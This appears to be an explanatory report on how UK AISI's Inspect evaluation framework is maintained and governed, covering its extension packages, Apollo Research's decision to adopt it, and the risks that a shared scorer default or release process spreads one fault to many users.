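Inspect's layers are newer and more loosely connected. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the current documentation, credits the core framework to the institute and Meridian Labs. Extension packages add features to the core, such as a new type of sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can run code without doing harm. An extension registers itself when a user installs it, and the core then loads it automatically. Evaluations use both the core and the extensions.

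UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* listed 26 packages in June 2026, up from 17 in February. Their maintainers include the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, METR, the Vector Institute and several individuals.

| Layer | Who decides | Who pays | Who repairs a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core framework | The institute and Meridian Labs | The British government and Meridian Labs | Their engineers, with help from outside contributors |
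| Extension packages | Whoever keeps each package | The keeper's organisation, or nobody | The keeper, if still active |
| Evaluations | The maintainers of Inspect Evals for tests in its repository, and authors for tests in its register | The institute has paid for much of the repository's upkeep, and authors cover their own | The same people |
| Laboratories and governments that run the tests | Each chooses which versions to use | Each pays for its own runs | They wait, send a repair or stay on an old version |

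Suppose the core's developers change how a sandbox starts and break all eight sandbox packages on the list. The institute would have to repair three of them, Meridian Labs two and the Vector Institute one. The other two belong to individuals, who might be on holiday or have lost interest. A laboratory that relied on either of those two packages would have to write the repair itself or stop updating the core. But a fault inside one sandbox package would leave the other seven working.

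The structure gives maintainers of Inspect extensions more freedom than Linux gives its contributors. METR can publish a new version of its own package without asking the institute. But nobody has to check an extension before its release, while in Linux each layer checks the work of the one below before users receive it.

Power is also more concentrated than the long list suggests. The institute and Meridian Labs maintain the core and 14 of the 26 extensions. The maintainers of the other 12 have no stated vote on changes to the core, even when those changes could break their packages. Ecosyste.ms data collected in August 2025 show no contribution guide, code of conduct or list of code owners in the core repository. Outsiders could not have looked up who made the core's rules unless the institute had published that information elsewhere.

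### Apollo's decision to depend on Inspect

Apollo Research spent three months deciding whether to rely on Inspect, another group's evaluation framework. Apollo had built its own lightweight framework over the previous year and run tens of thousands of test samples with it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* sets out the arguments on both sides.

The main attraction of a common framework was shared work. Every testing group needs secure sandboxes and a way to run many tasks at once, and building these separately wastes effort. Apollo had also found it painful to rewrite its tests for partners who used different software. With a shared framework, groups could exchange tests directly and compare their methods more easily.

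The drawbacks came mostly from losing control. Apollo's own framework automatically checked that data had the expected form, which Inspect did not do at the time. A tool for everyone would be more complicated than one built for Apollo, and its maintainers might put other users' requests first. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs. Apollo feared that, in the worst case, disagreements over the framework's design could seriously slow its work or prevent some of it.

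Suppose such a move takes 30 working days and then saves one day of maintenance a week. The group breaks even after 30 weeks. If the framework's owner abandons it and the group has to spend another 30 days moving again, it needs 60 weeks in total to break even. The expected life of the shared layer therefore matters as much as its features.

Apollo decided to switch to Inspect largely because it trusted the people in charge. Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years. By June 2026 Allaire had founded Meridian Labs, which now helps develop Inspect.

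This was a good outcome for Apollo, but it shows how informal users' influence was. Apollo was a heavy user with needs similar to the institute's, and it offered to contribute improvements. A volunteer who maintains one small test has much less to offer and could not expect a new feature overnight.

### One fault, many users

A fault in a shared layer also affects everyone who uses it. Suppose ten laboratories each write their own scorer, and each scorer has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault. On average, one laboratory will have a faulty scorer, and its results may look odd beside those of the other nine. If all ten use the same scorer, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all get the same wrong answer and, because their results agree, have no reason to be suspicious.

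Sharing can still be better overall. If the laboratories pool their checking and reduce the chance of a fault to 2 per cent, the expected number of laboratories with a faulty scorer falls from 1 to 0.2, although any fault that gets through affects them all.

A default setting in Inspect could spread a bias in this way. One of its standard scorers uses an AI model to judge whether an answer matches the correct one, and by default that model is the one being tested. If a model gets 120 of 200 questions right but also marks ten of its 80 wrong answers as correct, its score rises from 60 to 65 per cent. The documentation explains the default and how to change it, but everyone who uses this scorer and overlooks the default will produce a test with the same weakness.

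The release process is another place where one failure could affect every user. In 2025 Ecosyste.ms recorded two maintainers for the Inspect package and about 1.9 million downloads in a month. The number of users was far smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Still, someone who gained control of either maintainer's account might be able to send harmful code to laboratories and governments at once. With only two people able to publish, there are fewer accounts to protect, but also few people to take over if both are unavailable.

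Users can protect themselves by staying on a version they have tested and reading the changes before they update. This slows the spread of a new fault but does nothing about one already in the version they use. To find that kind of fault, they need to compare results with different software. A government whose decision about a model depends on a single test could ask another team to rebuild the test on EleutherAI's harness, which has its own scoring code, and investigate any difference between the two scores.
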